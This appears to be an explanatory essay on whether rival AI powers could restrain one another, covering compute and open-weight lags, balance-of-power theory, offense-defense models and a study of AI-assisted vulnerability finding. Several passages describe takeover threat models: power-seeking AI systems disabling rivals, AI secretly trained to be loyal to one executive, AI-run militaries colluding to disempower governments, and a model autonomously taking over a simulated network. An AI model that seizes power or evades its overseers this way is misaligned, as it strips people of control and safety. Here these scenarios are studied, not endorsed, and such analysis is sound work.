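# Conditions under which a multipolar AI world could constrain abuse of power

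## What it means for rival AI powers to check one another

In a multipolar AI world, several independent actors hold advanced artificial intelligence and none of them can dictate to the rest. In the opposite case, a single government, company or AI system is so far ahead that it can dictate to everyone else. The word "multipolar" comes from international relations, where a pole is a state strong enough that others have to take it into account. With AI the poles may also be companies, so *power* here means any state, bloc or company that controls the most capable AI and can act independently. A power abuses its position when it uses superior means to attack a rival, oppress the people under its control, or exploit weaker outsiders. Whether several powers would stop one another from doing so is an old question in politics, but AI may change how fast a lead grows, how much an attacker must spend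 or lose, and how many people a ruler needs.

### The technology and who holds it

Current AI models are very large collections of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train a model, a developer runs a program that processes enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialized chips, and answering users' requests afterwards takes more. This computing capacity is called *compute*, and analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, multiples of one widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. An actor's compute limits which models it can train and how many copies it can run at once. The number of copies matters a good deal when they do the work of programmers, analysts or drone operators.

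*Frontier AI* means the most capable systems at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. Most are closed, meaning the company keeps the model's parameters, or weights, on its own servers and can monitor requests, refuse them, or cut off a customer's access. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights instead. Anyone with enough computing power can then download the model and use it as they like, including for cyberattacks (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. But a small country that downloads a model with two trillion parameters still needs the hardware to run it.

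Developers also use AI to build better AI, which could make a small lead matter more. A *lag* is the time by which a follower trails the leader in reaching a given capability. At an ordinary pace of research, a follower with a three-month lag is three months of progress behind. If AI speeds research up tenfold, the same lag amounts to thirty months of progress at the old pace. Cotra (*Could a company overpower nations?*, 2026) sees a good chance that a company a few months ahead at that point would soon have systems vastly more powerful than any competitor's, though she stresses that much depends on how quickly the acceleration comes. Such a company might gain a *decisive advantage*, a military or economic lead so large that rivals can no longer resist or catch up.

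Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the main competitors at the American AI frontier in late 2026, according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. The US government relies on these companies for the technology, but it can use contracts, courts and its army to pressure them. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, recounts that after Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its model in operations in Iran. The White House has since taken a softer line. On September 29, 2026, it announced an accord with the industry that in effect told the companies to police themselves, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order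 and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president spoke that day in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Segal considers it unsettled whether the firms or the state governs AI.

China has dozens of developers, and many of them publish their models' weights. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score on December 3, 2026 that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Other estimates are somewhat longer than Raschka's three months. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months for the leading open-weight models in the first part of 2026. For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months, while the UK's AI Security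 Institute found four to seven, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). All of these figures probably understate the distance to the true frontier, because companies have models they have not released.

It is less clear that the Chinese developers are separate powers. On October 16, 2026, Beijing published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and could restrict models of two trillion parameters or more (Chan, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, 2026). It exempts technology that is already public through open-source release (Xinhua, *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies*, 2026). Within a week, two developers, DeepSeek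 and MiniMax, had completed a state registration process for open release and overseas licensing (ChinaTechNews.com, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Catherine Thorbecke sees the draft as a sign that Beijing can shut off the outflow whenever it chooses (*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, The Straits Times, 2026). Dozens of companies that compete fiercely for customers may therefore count as a single power in resisting Washington but have no power to resist Beijing. Segal describes the present AI world as bipolar, American and Chinese. It looks multipolar only if the American companies count as powers in their own right.

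### Three kinds of abuse

A rival power that is attacked has its own models and chips and strong reason to fight back. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the term *trampling* for what foreign governments may fear most from an American lead in AI: that the United States would use a decisive advantage to undermine their countries' survival.

Unlike rival powers, the victims of oppression at home usually have no frontier AI. A government might use AI for mass surveillance and for policing without human officers. A company within the country might do something similar. Cotra imagines law enforcement and the military relying on a single company's AI, which the company has secretly trained to be loyal to its chief executive. A foreign power might notice either abuse and disapprove, but it loses little if the abuse continues and may even gain from turmoil in a competitor's society.

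Exploitation of outsiders falls between these cases. Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. An outsider has a strong motive to resist but few means. Competition among the powers for its business helps, since a country that loses access to an American service can download a Chinese model if it has the chips to run it. Agreement among the powers weakens its position, and even two powers that keep each other well in check can agree to divide up the other countries.

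A condition that restrains one of these abuses may do nothing about another, or make it worse. Cheap and reliable defense protects a country from invasion, but it also protects a dictator there from outsiders who might help his subjects. Equal compute among the powers does nothing to protect a country that has no compute.

### How a check works

Suppose one power uses its AI to break into another's electricity grid. To stop it, someone must first notice the intrusion and work out who is behind it. Someone must also have the means to resist, such as AI good enough to find and fix the grid's vulnerabilities, or access to a market or chip supply that they can withhold. They must also be willing to use those means, and third parties often aren't, because whoever resists bears the burden while everyone benefits. Finally, resisting must not ruin the resister. A state that can defend its grid only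 by starting a war it expects to lose will probably put up with the intrusion.

The check works only if all four steps succeed, so it can be unreliable even when each step is fairly reliable. If each step succeeded 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the check would work about 41 percent of the time. In practice the steps are not independent. A government that expects that resisting would ruin it will lack the will to begin, and may prefer not to look too closely for abuse.

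A check does most of its good by deterrence, when a would-be abuser foresees the response and holds back. If the abuser gains *G* by getting away with the act, loses *L* if the others stop it, and faces a probability *p* of being stopped, then in a simple model the abuse has a negative expected value when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). With *p* at 41 percent, the loss has to be more than about 1.44 times the gain to deter the abuser. A decisive advantage makes deterrence harder because it makes *G* enormous. A power might run risks for permanent dominance that it would never run for a border province or a trade concession.

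*The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, makes a similar point about treaties. States must believe that others will detect violations and respond to them, but leaders may be unwilling to take the harshest response, military action against a rival's AI project. The paper partly addresses this problem by arguing that leaders worried enough to hold back their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the treaty on others.

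Five conditions would strengthen the chain, each at a different place:

- Rivals who can see each other's capabilities, helped by *verification* (checking, by inspection or technical means, that another party does what it has declared or agreed), are more likely to notice an abuse.
- Roughly equal access to compute gives potential resisters the means, since a power that cannot train or run comparable systems has little to resist with.
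- An *offense-defense balance* (what an attacker must spend to succeed, compared with what the defender must spend to stop it) that favors the defender, a situation known as *defense-dominant*, lets the resister survive at a price it can afford.
- Rules that the powers enforce among themselves work mainly on the will, because each can expect others to share the cost and expects a penalty for standing aside.
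- Rulers' *dependence on consent*, their need for many people to work, fight, administer or pay taxes willingly, puts both the means and the will to resist inside the abusing power itself, where soldiers and officials can refuse.

### Madison, Hume and the missing superior

The classic statement of setting power against power is *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed US Constitution, probably written by James Madison. It proposes to stop one branch of government from absorbing the others by giving the people who run each branch the "constitutional means, and personal motives, to resist encroachments of the others". This can work even if officeholders aren't virtuous, as long as they are protective of their own position and equipped to defend it in proportion to the danger.

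Madison thought the primary control on government was its dependence on the people, and he called rivalry among officeholders an auxiliary precaution. If AI lets rulers do without the people's cooperation, rivalry will have to do more to restrain them than Madison intended. He also argued that it is hard to unite a majority behind an unjust cause in a large republic with many interests. By the same reasoning, two or four AI powers could combine against outsiders rather easily.

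The branches of one government share a constitution, courts and an electorate, and their disputes can end in a judgment that both sides obey. The United States and China have no such shared authority above them. Madison compared a society in which the stronger faction can freely oppress the weaker to the state of nature. His system of checks and balances fits American companies better than governments, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all answer to the same courts. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) applies the constitutional approach to AI, with four actors (the people, the state, enterprises and AI itself). It considers whether each can effectively check the others and whether power shifts gradually enough for the rest to adapt. Its tools include competition law and individuals' rights to contest decisions, which require a state that can enforce them.

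*Of the Balance of Power* (1752), by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, is the better guide for powers with no common superior. Hume described how the Greek republics repeatedly sided with the weaker power. Athens supported Thebes against Sparta until Thebes won at Leuctra, then immediately switched to Sparta's side. No authority ordered this, and Hume thought it made little difference whether envy or prudence motivated it.

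Hume was just as interested in the failure to balance against Rome, which he blamed on princes who had the means to resist but lacked the foresight and the will. Rome subdued its neighbors one after another without ever facing a general league. Philip of Macedon stayed neutral at first during Hannibal's invasion of Italy, then agreed with Hannibal to help Carthage conquer Italy in return for its help afterward in subduing the Greek commonwealths. Only Hiero of Syracuse, though an ally of Rome, sent help to Carthage in an earlier crisis, because he saw that Carthage's fall would leave nobody to oppose Rome. Hume thought a simple treaty between Carthage and its neighbor Massinissa would have kept the Romans out of Africa altogether.

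Hume also saw a danger in resisting a rival for too long. Britain had good reason to resist France, but it fought on for years after reasonable terms were on offer, ran up heavy debts, and encouraged allies to refuse peace because they expected Britain to pay for the war. The leagues in his essay protect states from conquest. None of them forms to rescue a ruler's own subjects, so his examples offer little reassurance about oppression at home.

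### Several powers, one winner, or a ruinous race

AI powers can check one another only if there are several of them, and experts disagree sharply about whether there will be. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) sorts expert views into three groups. The *dominance doctrine* holds that the first actor to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field, will be able to overpower everyone else. The *extinction doctrine* holds that humanity will probably lose control of such a system, with extinction or permanent subjugation as the likely result. The *replacement doctrine* holds that AI will take over much of the work humans now do without overturning the existing order of states and economies.

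The argument that a single power would win has two parts. First, once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage compounds and followers cannot catch up. Second, the leader turns its superior AI into weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate or defenses that make nuclear deterrence useless, and disarms its opponents with little loss to itself. If this is right, any check has to work before the leader pulls that far ahead, because afterwards nobody could stop it. Even after a victory, the winning state's own people could be oppressed. Amadori and colleagues note the possibility of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the superintelligence overthrows the winning state's political and military authorities.

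People who expect several powers to persist argue first that the leader will be only slightly ahead. If each new generation of AI takes three months to train, a leader three months ahead is one generation ahead, which may not be enough to disarm anyone. New chips and power plants take even longer to build. A leader that could beat any single rival might also lose to a coalition of them, the kind of balancing Hume saw among the ancient Greek states. And where many AI systems of similar strength exist, the others may be able to contain one that goes wrong, whereas a single dominant AI has to be right the first time. The replacement doctrine partly supports this view, because it predicts that sovereign states will survive. But those states could survive without restraining one another, even if each oppressed its own people.

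Others think the competition itself is the danger. Some adherents of the extinction doctrine accept that the great powers will race, and argue that racing leads developers to cut corners on safety. Cotra worries a great deal about one company dominating, but she is wary of the obvious remedy of keeping several companies at the same level, because a tighter race leaves less slack for making the systems safe. She also suggests that if the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries both had goals of their own, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, and the rivalry would then no longer be a check. *The Closing Window* adds that every additional actor makes an agreement on restraint harder to reach.

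These camps disagree about facts that nobody has yet observed, chiefly how much a lead would grow as research speeds up and whether the builders of a superintelligence could control it. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hold parts of more than one doctrine. They also collect estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, which range from zero for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to over 95 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject.

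The disagreement can itself also cause harm. A government that believes the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest may treat a rival's ordinary progress as preparation for an attack and take extreme measures to stop it. A rival that sees AI as one more industry would see those measures as unprovoked aggression, and each government would believe that it was the one checking the other's power.

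## When a defender can hold out against a leader: timing and scale

A power that is behind in AI can resist the leader without matching it, as long as it can make an attack fail or do the leader more harm than the leader will accept. How hard that is depends on the offense-defense balance, the relative ease of attack and defense. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) treat this balance as specific to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, so a country can be very hard to invade but quite easy to hack.

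### Measuring the balance

The usual measure of the offense-defense balance is a ratio of costs. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. At that ratio, the defender is protected only from attackers with less than three times its resources. A leader with ten times as much to spend can win even when defense is much cheaper than attack.

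The ratio may also change as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore begin with a function *F*(*A*, *D*), the success an attacker can expect when it invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. One can then calculate either the ratio of investments that gives the attacker a certain level of success, or the attacker's expected success at a certain ratio. The second measure makes more sense for something like a cyberattack on infrastructure, which can partly succeed.

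Some people judge the offense-defense balance by the damage attackers do. By that measure, according to Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), cyberattacks have cost a lot of money but had fairly muted military effects. Lohn also considers coercion and inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. By an old rule of thumb, an invading army needs three times the defender's troops, but many experts think the attacker has the advantage in cyberspace. Cost estimates for offensive cyber operations differ by six orders of magnitude, so they don't settle who has the advantage. Lohn doubts that a single offense-defense balance is feasible or even desirable, and thinks it more useful to ask whether AI will shift the advantage toward attackers or defenders.

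A shift toward defense isn't always an improvement. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few arms are enough to deter an attack. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter an attack. A large offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. Defensive AI that reduced a large offensive advantage to a moderate one could therefore leave both states worse off.

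### A race between attack, lag and defense

Cost ratios leave out time, which matters a great deal when one side gets a new technology first. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put time at the center of their lag-attack-defense model in a draft, *The Polarity Problem*. In the model, the first autonomous, power-seeking AI system tries to disable all potential rivals as soon as it can, and the next one tries to protect itself before that happens. An attack fails if the target has a defense ready. Otherwise, it permanently disempowers the target.

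The clock starts when the leader begins its *takeoff*, the period in which a new system comes to act on its own and becomes able to plan an attack or a defense. Takeoff lasts *TT* for both systems. The follower begins its takeoff later, by the lag *LT*. After takeoff, it takes *AT* to plan and execute an attack and *DT* to plan and execute a defense. So the leader can strike at *TT* + *AT*, and the follower is safe from *LT* + *TT* + *DT* onward. The leader wins outright when the strike comes first:

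*TT* + *AT* < *LT* + *TT* + *DT*

Takeoff time is on both sides and cancels, which leaves

*AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

The follower can survive only if its lag plus the time it needs to prepare a defense is shorter than the time the leader needs to prepare an attack. It loses before it can do anything if the lag alone is longer than the attack time, and it loses even with no lag if defense takes longer than attack. With a lag of about three months, like that of the best Chinese open-weight model, the follower would survive only if a decisive attack took over three months longer to prepare than the defense.

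Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as normally distributed. The leader wins whenever the margin *LT* + *DT* − *AT* is above zero. If the three times are independent, the margin is also normally distributed. Its mean is the mean of *LT* plus the mean of *DT* minus the mean of *AT*, and its variance is the sum of the three variances.

If the unit in their long-lag example is days, the lag averages 60 days with a standard deviation of 3. The attack averages 6 days and the defense 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The leader's margin is the lag plus the defense time minus the attack time, so it averages 60 + 3 − 6 = 57 days, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3. Zero is 17 standard deviations below that average, so the leader wins with a probability of practically 1.

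In their example with a slow attack, the lag averages 15 days and the attack 30, each with a standard deviation of 3, while the defense is unchanged. The margin now averages 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4. The leader wins only if the margin is more than 2.75 standard deviations above its average, which has a probability of about 0.003.

The 0.003 probability depends heavily on the narrow spreads. If all three times had a standard deviation of 10 days, the same averages would give the leader about a 24 percent chance. A lag of 27 days instead of 15 would give the leader an even chance with the original spreads.

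The general speed of events also matters. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which an attack takes 100 units of time, a defense takes 50, and the lag is 51. The leader wins because the attack takes 100 units and the lag plus defense takes 101. If scarce resources make both attack and defense take 50 percent longer, the attack takes 150 and the lag plus defense only 126, so the follower survives. Followers do worse when attack and defense both speed up. If both become ten times faster in the slow-attack example, the attack takes 3 days while the lag plus defense takes 15.3, so the leader wins even though AI has sped up both sides equally. The follower can avoid this only if the lag shrinks too.

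### Loosening the assumptions

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein drop the assumption that the leader always attacks, and have it weigh the gain from victory against the loss from failure. In one of their examples, the leader is at least 92 percent sure of winning. Attacking would then be a bad choice only if the leader stood to lose more than 11.5 times as much from failure as it would gain from victory (0.92 divided by 0.08). If failing is no worse than never having attacked, any chance of success is enough reason to attack. Retaliation and lost trade therefore matter even where the defense itself is poor.

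A leader with several rivals must beat each of them in time, and the one with the shortest lag is often the hardest to beat. The leader must also divide its resources among them. If it had a 92 percent chance against each of three rivals, independently, it would beat all three about 78 percent of the time. Rivals running the same software would give less protection, since one attack might work on all of them. Leaders may also be unsure that they are ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think such doubt discourages attacks, and suggest giving AI systems less information about one another. This suggestion is in tension with the case for verification, though they acknowledge that information can prevent conflict when the parties can bargain.

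The condition so far assumes equal takeoff times for simplicity. If they differ, it becomes *AT* < *LT* + *DT* + (*TT* of the follower − *TT* of the leader). A follower with more chips might take off faster and make up part of its lag, but one that spends longer making its AI safe would fall further behind. In the long-lag example, the follower would have to complete takeoff more than 57 days faster than the leader to survive.

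The claim that the length and shape of takeoff don't matter is harder to accept, because it assumes that a completed defense always holds, however powerful the attacker has become. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss a counterexample from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to a crossover point, after which progress is so fast that it reaches strong superintelligence in three more months. A project with a six-month lead would reach superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover point, and any defense the rival had built by then might offer little protection. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein agree that if the chance of victory depended on relative capability, the shape of takeoff would matter.

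Victory can also be partial or come over several rounds. *The Polarity Problem* allows for only one round, but a damaged follower might recover, and a leader might try again with better AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models racing states and rates the winner's advantage from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all). A leader with an advantage of 0.3 might extract concessions from its rivals without being able to disarm them.

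The lag-attack-defense model also rules out bargaining, although war is costly and both sides could gain from a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this by citing two reasons for war given by the political scientist James Fearon. Rivals have incentives to misrepresent their strength, and they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. Even if a follower makes concessions, the leader may still attack later, when it is stronger. *The Polarity Problem* seems to have remained a draft. The Center for AI Safety's profile *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* lists it without a journal, beside another paper by the same pair that was published in one. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein turned from timing to a bargaining model of war. He argues that failures of information and commitment are especially likely between AI and humanity, partly because AI systems' capabilities are hard to measure.

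States and companies differ from the actors in the model. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider their model a poor fit for conflicts between AIs and humans, since lag and takeoff have no natural meaning for human actors, and disempowering humanity would probably look more like a conventional war than a cyberattack. A government already has an army, some systems not connected to any network, and perhaps nuclear weapons, so it has done part of its *DT* before the race begins. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that nuclear deterrence makes a decisive advantage less likely and that a takeoff lasting months or years would give a rival time to notice and respond. A company is closer to the model because most of what it has to protect is digital, but it can call on a government with police and soldiers if attacked.

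Existing weapons also let a follower attack first. In the lag-attack-defense model, a follower's attack rarely works because the follower must finish its own takeoff before striking, but a state with missiles doesn't have to wait. Delaney examines a forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers would use cyberattacks, or even strikes on data centers and power supplies, to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Leaders could strike early too. Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat a first strike even if a superintelligence planned it, and others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) recounts. The paper adds that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

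### When both sides invest more

How long attack and defense take depends on how much effort each side puts in. AI lets both sides put in far more, for example by running thousands of copies to search software for flaws or by deploying large fleets of drones. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that when both sides increase their effort, the change often favors attackers at first and defenders later.

They work this out for *zero-days*, software flaws that the developers and users don't know about. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz exploited four. In their model, an attacker gains a usable flaw when it finds one that the defender has missed.

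Suppose a system has 100 flaws, the attacker and defender each find *k* of them at random, and the defender fixes the ones it finds. Each flaw the attacker finds has a *k*/100 chance of being fixed, so the attacker is left with about *k*(1 − *k*/100) usable flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker has about 9, because two small searches rarely turn up the same flaws. If each finds 50, the attacker has about 25. If each finds 90, the attacker again has about 9, because the defender has fixed nearly all the flaws.

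This works only if the defender keeps up with the attacker. The table compares a defender that finds as many flaws as the attacker with one that finds half as many.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Usable flaws if the defender finds as many | Usable flaws if the defender finds half as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

If the defender finds only half as many flaws as the attacker, the number the attacker can use keeps growing until the attacker has found them all. Only then does further effort on both sides begin to help the defender. A smaller shortfall also helps the attacker. If the attacker finds 90 flaws and the defender finds 80, the attacker has 18 usable ones, twice as many as if the defender had also found 90. A power whose AI is several months behind could easily be in that position.

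If one flaw is enough to shut down a power grid, having 9 usable flaws may be as bad as having 25. At equal effort, the defender would have to find 99 of the 100 flaws to bring the expected number of usable ones back below one. The model also assumes that developers add no new flaws in the meantime and that flaws are fixed as soon as they are found, which is optimistic for power stations and hospitals that install updates slowly. But it also assumes that the two searches are unrelated. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

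Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in ground invasions, where an attacker can concentrate its forces at one point while the defender has to guard the whole front. Suppose the front in their model has ten points, each side can usefully put at most one unit of troops at each point, and the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage to break through. If each side has one unit in total, 0.8 of a unit gets through. That rises to 1.2 units when each side has two or three, and falls to zero when each has five.

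The pattern requires that a defender can eventually cover every point of attack, which is doubtful for missile defense. If each interceptor stops its missile 90 percent of the time and the defender has one interceptor per missile, an attack with 10 missiles will score one hit on average, and an attack with 1,000 will score 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could ever put up a complete wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Defensive drones have a better chance of covering the space around a target, because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. The difficulty of missile defense helps a weaker nuclear power, because the leader will find it harder to make itself safe from retaliation if hits increase as both sides add missiles.

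### Layers of defense and relative speed

An attacker that has found one flaw usually still has to get past other defenses, such as passwords, restricted permissions and intrusion detection. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks how well these layers would hold if AI enabled enormous numbers of different attacks.

Suppose an attack must get through *n* layers of defense, each failing with probability *p*. Among *N* independent attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ. With ten layers that each fail 43 percent of the time, the risk from five attacks is about one in a thousand. Each further layer lets the defender face about 2.3 times as many attacks at the same risk, so seventeen more layers are enough for a millionfold increase in attacks. The calculation holds only if the layers fail independently. Ten security products that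 rely on the same faulty component may amount to a single layer.

Lohn also considers layers meant only to slow attackers until the defender notices them. If *λ* is the rate at which the defender detects intruders and *τ* is the time it takes to get through a layer, an intruder passes all *n* layers unnoticed with probability e^(−*λτn*). The product *λτ* is the speed of detection relative to attack. When *λτ* is 1 and there are twenty layers, a single attack has about two chances in a billion of succeeding, and a million attacks have about a 0.2 percent chance of producing at least one breach.

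A power can survive being greatly outnumbered by a leader's AI agents, but not being much slower than they are. If attackers and defenders both become twice as fast, *λτ* stays at 1. The attackers can make twice as many attempts in the same period, which raises the risk to about 0.4 percent, but one extra layer more than offsets this. If only the attackers become twice as fast, *λτ* falls to 0.5. Each attack is then about 22,000 times as likely to succeed, and a million attempts will almost certainly produce a breach. The defender would need forty layers to restore the original level of risk.

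Attackers that learn from their failures are more dangerous. In the extreme case, an attacker fails once at each layer and then knows how to beat it, so fifteen layers fall in thirty attempts. In Lohn's less extreme main example, each of the fifteen layers takes about twenty attempts to break, and every attempt has a 5 percent chance of being detected. Against 100,000 attackers, the chance of at least one breach is under 5 percent, provided the defender repairs every layer after catching an intruder. Doubling the number of attackers slightly less than doubles that risk, but halving the chance of detection to 2.5 percent makes a breach practically certain. If better AI mainly makes attackers harder to notice, the odds shift in the attackers' favor.

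Defenders do have one advantage in speed, because they can slow things down on purpose. Lohn mentions requiring human approval for risky actions, throttling data transfers and locking accounts after failed attempts, all of which raise *τ*. Some attacks are slow anyway, because a person has to open a deceptive email or because stolen files can move only as fast as the network allows. Many attackers also hold back to avoid setting off alarms. In the lag-attack-defense model, such delays lengthen the attack without necessarily lengthening the defense. In the example where the leader won by 100 to 101, two more units of delay would have saved the follower. The delays also slow the defender's own staff, and an operator who needs approval for every switch will take longer to restore a damaged power grid.

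## Evidence on whether AI favors attackers or defenders

Software companies and the hackers who attack their products both need to find flaws in code. AI models have become very good at this, which helps both sides. Which side gains more depends on who gets the better model first, how fast defenders fix the flaws they find, and whether the fixes reach the machines under attack. Researchers had little data on any of this until 2026, and almost all of what they have now comes from software. The evidence on biology and cryptography is thinner, but in both fields a defender who is late may be unable to catch up.

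### A head start for defenders: Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find a software flaw and write a working exploit for it with little human help. There were twelve launch partners, among them Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, the security firm CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. IBM joined in May. The partners were to use the model defensively, on their own software and on open-source code. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not get it, because Anthropic already barred them from all its models. Independent researchers who earn money by reporting flaws to software makers could not get it either.

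Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used this division to measure how much a better model helps a defender. He compared the 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei and Lenovo, from six months before the launch to six months after. He subtracted the change in disclosures at the Chinese firms, which lacked access, from the change at the Glasswing firms. This method is sound if disclosures in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Mosk found no significant divergence before the Glasswing firms gained access, and no effect when he tested the method with a launch date a year too early.

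The Chinese firms had their own AI, but it was weaker. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2, one of the most capable Chinese models, scored 21.4. Mosk therefore measured the advantage of having a frontier model over a weaker one, which is close to what a power whose AI lags behind would want to know.

Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 extra flaws a month for a firm that had averaged 29. High-impact flaws rose most, to about two and a half times the earlier number. The number of published flaws found by the average firm's own staff rose from about 4 a month to about 32. The firms do not seem to have been publishing a backlog of old reports, since the median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. Repairs also kept pace. In one steady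 stream of outside reports, Mosk can rule out an increase of more than about 13 percent in the time vendors took to fix flaws.

Disclosing a flaw also tells attackers where to look, so the surge in disclosures could have helped them. Yet the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent, relative to the Chinese firms. The share that attackers were already exploiting on the day of disclosure, Mosk's measure of zero-days, fell by about 70 percent. The results were less clear-cut when he repeated the comparison with 26 large firms outside China that had no access at the launch.

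| Outcome at the Glasswing firms | Relative to Chinese firms | Relative to large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | up about 120% | up about 40% (borderline) |
| Share exploited within one month | down 0.9 points from 1.4% | down 0.6 points from 1.6% (not significant) |
| Share exploited within three months | down 0.8 points from 1.7% (not significant) | down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
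| Share already exploited at disclosure | down 0.8 points from 1.2% | down 0.9 points from 1.4% |
| Number exploited | too few Chinese cases for reliable estimates | no significant change |

The rise in disclosures is smaller in the right-hand column partly because that comparison had to stop in May 2026, when the effect was still growing and Anthropic had not yet extended access to about 150 more organizations.

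The number of exploited flaws matters more for security than the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. If firms disclose 350 flaws a month and attackers exploit 6.5 of them, the share is 1.9 percent. If disclosures double and the number exploited stays the same, the share falls to 0.9 percent. Mosk attributes the decline to this dilution and calls it suggestive. The model found flaws that attackers were not using, and it is not yet known how many of them attackers would have found later. He expects any real fall in zero-days to take time, because by the launch attackers had already largely prepared the ones they would use between April and September. His counts rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate change in either direction.

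The study has other limits. Anthropic picked the firms, which are among the largest and best-staffed software makers, so a typical company might gain less. Mosk can observe only the flaws that firms disclosed. Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while his estimates imply about 470 additional disclosures a month, so many known flaws may remain unfixed. He can also observe when a vendor issues a fix, but not when users install it. Attacks on Chinese products often go unnoticed for months. The median first evidence of exploitation comes 175 days after disclosure for those products, compared with the same day for the Glasswing firms. As a result, his main window included only eight Chinese cases of exploitation detected within three months of disclosure, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms.

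Project Glasswing is evidence of how much a lead in AI capability helps defenders. Its main limit as evidence on the balance between attack and defense is that the attackers did not have Mythos Preview. Mosk expects the two sides' relative capabilities to decide the race once attackers have comparable models.

### What the models can do to a network nobody is watching

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack by building simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and letting models try to take them over. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step route to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded at the time only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own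 once it had initial access.

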